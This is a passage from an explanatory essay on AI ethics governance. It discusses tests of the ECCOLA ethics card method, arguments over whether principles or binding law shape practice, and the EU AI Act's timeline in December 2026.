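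The group was already working on a method of its own. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021), in *ECCOLA*, presented a deck of 21 cards, which they had drawn mainly from the IEEE and EU guidelines. Six cards deal with transparency, and three each with accountability and with safety and security. Fairness, which the survey had left out, has two. Each card explains why an issue matters, what to do about it and what it looks like in practice, and has space for notes. Many software teams work in "sprints", short periods with a fixed set of tasks, and the cards fit into that rhythm:

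1. Before the project starts, everyone reads the cards. The team sorts them by the stage at which they will be useful, sets aside any that seem irrelevant and records why.
2. At the start of each sprint, the team picks the cards that bear on the coming work.
3. During the sprint, team members keep those cards at hand and write down what they did and discussed.
4. At the end, they check that they took the actions they had planned, revise the selection and begin again.

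The notes record the team's choices and trade-offs, a kind of documentation that many companies in the survey lacked. The cards mostly contain questions, which the team has to answer. A team that considers a privacy problem, decides to ignore it and writes that down has followed the method correctly.

### What the tests of ECCOLA showed

Before designing ECCOLA, the researchers had five student teams try RESOLVEDD, an existing tool from business ethics. The students talked about ethics and left a clearer record of their work while the tool was required, but their commitment quickly vanished once it became optional.

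The researchers then tried three early versions of ECCOLA on 27 student teams developing ideas for autonomous shipping. The students found the cards too academic. Fifty-three percent of the teams used the cards about ethical principles, compared with an average of 75% for the other cards. The accountability cards were among the least popular, and accountability had also been among the least popular topics in de Lamare's data. Later versions went to two people on a blockchain project, to researchers at workshops and to three companies, where 11 people used them. The companies said that ECCOLA fitted the way they already worked, but the researchers had not yet held formal interviews there or collected any cards with notes.

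No test of ECCOLA had a control group, and Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that it leads to more ethical systems. They also make the more modest claim that it gets developers to think about ethics more than they would without a tool, but they contradict themselves on whether their data can establish this, first writing that the data cannot and later that they can. Their argument rests partly on the claim that companies otherwise largely ignore ethics, for which they cite their own earlier work. That overstates what the survey found, since about half of the companies had a fallback plan. According to *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021), nobody had yet analysed ECCOLA beyond its own development and validation.

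The main objection to relying on methods is that a method does not make a company want to use it. The RESOLVEDD test is direct evidence of this, though only from students. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) cites counterevidence from an early validation, in which ECCOLA made developers and product managers more attentive to ethics even when nobody enforced its use. But attention during a trial is easier to get than lasting use under a deadline. People who tried ECCOLA also picked the cards they liked instead of going through the full process each time, so the researchers made picking part of the method. They admit that they don't know whether users leave out cards that matter. A company that finds accountability awkward can leave out the three accountability cards and still say that it uses ECCOLA.

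By 2021 some companies were volunteering to work with the researchers. This is encouraging, but companies that volunteer are the ones that need the least persuading. Work on methods has continued at the same university. Marianna Jantunen, one of ECCOLA's developers, has since proposed a five-stage model that companies can use to judge how prepared they are for ethical problems, and a way of writing ethical user stories (University of Jyväskylä, *Dissertation*, 2025).

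### Turning principles into law

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, thought that the lack of methods was only part of the problem. AI guidelines had converged on principles much like those of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

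Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and private companies and their staff owe their main duty to shareholders. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals face financial pressure too, but they work under strict rules that protect patients from it.

Medicine has a long professional history and has revised its standards after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines with no such shared history, and they may never meet the people their systems harm. They can all agree on "fairness" because the word is vague, and not discover that they mean different things by it until they have to build something.

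The third difference is in methods. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies have spent a long time working out how medical principles apply to difficult cases. Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but mostly academics had tried them, under less commercial pressure. ECCOLA is meant to fill this gap.

A negligent doctor can be sued and lose the licence to practise. The IEEE and the ACM can only expel a member, who can still write software. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. That might explain why the studies from other fields that McNamara and colleagues cited had conflicting results on whether codes work.

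If Mittelstadt is right, a deck of cards cannot be enough, because it doesn't change whom a company answers to or what happens when the company does wrong. He suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, also wanted to regulate the profession, but asked whom a state could hold to standards if the law does not recognise software developers as a profession.

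The survey gives this position some support. Many respondents thought meeting the legal minimum was enough, so raising that minimum should change what their companies do. The GDPR is another example, since Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners often traced their awareness of privacy to it. Awareness is not the same as good practice, but no voluntary guideline in the evidence so far has had such a broad effect.

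### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act should be a good test of binding rules once the duties closest to the survey's questions apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, the law is only partly in force and will take full effect in 2028.

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Apply since February 2025 |
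| Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | Apply since August 2025; the EU's AI Office can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | Postponed to August 2028 |

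An amendment in 2026 caused the postponements. It did not change the content of the high-risk duties in the listed fields, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Mills (2026) adds in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The amendment also made things simpler for smaller organisations and extended the restrictions to sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project.

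A company that built a recruitment tool like Amazon's today would therefore have another year before the Act required it to manage the tool's risks. Nobody can yet say whether those duties work better than the guidelines did. Some critics think the duties are too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time.

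A more basic objection to binding rules is that they can produce paperwork without producing better systems. The survey also supports this objection, because if many companies do only what the law requires, a law that requires a document will get them to produce a document. A company could satisfy a rule on fallback plans with a plan nobody has rehearsed. Deng and colleagues therefore urge lawmakers to write rules that companies can implement, and to care more about real accountability than about procedure. The objection is a reason to write rules carefully but a weak reason to have none, since an inspector can ask to see a plan and find out whether anyone has tried it.

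Deng and colleagues also point out that companies build capacity when they expect regulation. The prospect of the AI Act may therefore have already done some good. Postponing the Act could undo part of that if companies conclude that deadlines aren't firm.

### Principles as preparation for law

Some people defend guidelines without claiming that developers follow them. They argue that principles help shape later laws and technical standards, and give the public a basis for holding companies accountable. The survey covered only practice inside companies, so it cannot refute this argument.

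Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, rejects governing AI by principles. Munn argues that terms such as "fairness" are so vague that a company can define them to suit a product it has already designed. The principles also have little influence in an industry, and in university courses, that mostly ignore ethics, and breaking them carries no penalty. Worse, in Munn's view, they use up money and expertise that could go to something more effective, and they help companies put off regulation. Munn's evidence includes the interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues in which people denied taking ethics into account but described relevant work.

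Defenders of guidelines reply that Munn has picked out the bad ones, and that others contain dozens of specific requirements. They argue that a requirement doesn't need technical instructions as long as a non-ethicist can tell whether a company has met it. Vague general principles can even be useful. If a condition is more common in one group than in another and no system can predict it perfectly, a developer cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. A general principle of fairness lets the developer choose among these measures case by case, and a good guideline requires the developer to make that choice and explain it.

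The defenders accept that guidelines lack penalties and that enforcement has to come from outside, though not always from an inspector. With the CE mark, for example, manufacturers themselves declare that a product meets EU requirements. A company could also legally bind itself to a guideline by announcing that it follows it.

The defenders add that many guidelines already include Munn's own proposals, such as audits, transparency and consulting the people affected. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 guidelines that one review examined. This reply succeeds only in part, because Munn also wants lawsuits, fines and bans, which a guideline can recommend but cannot impose. Both sides therefore agree that guidelines need backing from elsewhere, but they disagree about whether publishing guidelines makes that backing more or less likely.

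The EU's experience suggests that publishing principles can make binding law more likely. The EU published its guidelines in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act's duties on data governance and human oversight take up themes from the guidelines, though this doesn't prove that the law would have looked different without them. Mittelstadt, who expected little from principles, wrote that the approach would count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users, a condition the AI Act goes some way towards meeting.

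On the other side, Mittelstadt also observed that companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to legislate. In a review of 200 documents, Corrêa and colleagues report that only 18.7% of those from government bodies proposed anything legally binding. Across the whole review, 98% served only as non-binding "soft law", but that figure is less informative because the review set out to collect guidelines and recommendations. Even legislation can evidently consist of principles. In 2021, the lower house of Brazil's parliament approved an AI bill made up of "foundations and principles", and Corrêa and colleagues feared that a bill with prohibitions and sanctions was still a long way off.

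### From ordinary software companies to leading AI developers

The survey is weak evidence about how well the developers of the most capable AI models will keep the voluntary safety commitments they have made, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. These commitments resemble ethics guidelines in that they usually carry no legal penalty, but the survey was about ordinary software companies. Vakkuri and colleagues wanted to know whether the debate on ethics had reached "smaller industry players", and although some multinationals took part, the article has no separate results for them.

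If leading developers break their commitments, they will probably do so for different reasons than small companies. A small company may never have heard of the IEEE's guidelines, whereas a leading developer knows its own promises because it wrote them, and it can pay people to carry them out. Journalists and researchers also watch it more closely. But it may lose more by keeping a promise if a competitor releases a model first. The survey's figures could therefore make leading developers look worse or better than they are. The survey also had no questions about dangerous abilities.

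Munn gives the example of Google, which in 2019 announced an outside council to review whether its projects complied with its AI principles. The council was to have no power to stop a project. This shows that the principles had weak enforcement, but it doesn't show whether Google broke them. To find that out, researchers would have to decide beforehand what would count as keeping each promise, then check what the company did. Public documents would provide only part of the evidence, because a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a policy that its staff ignore.
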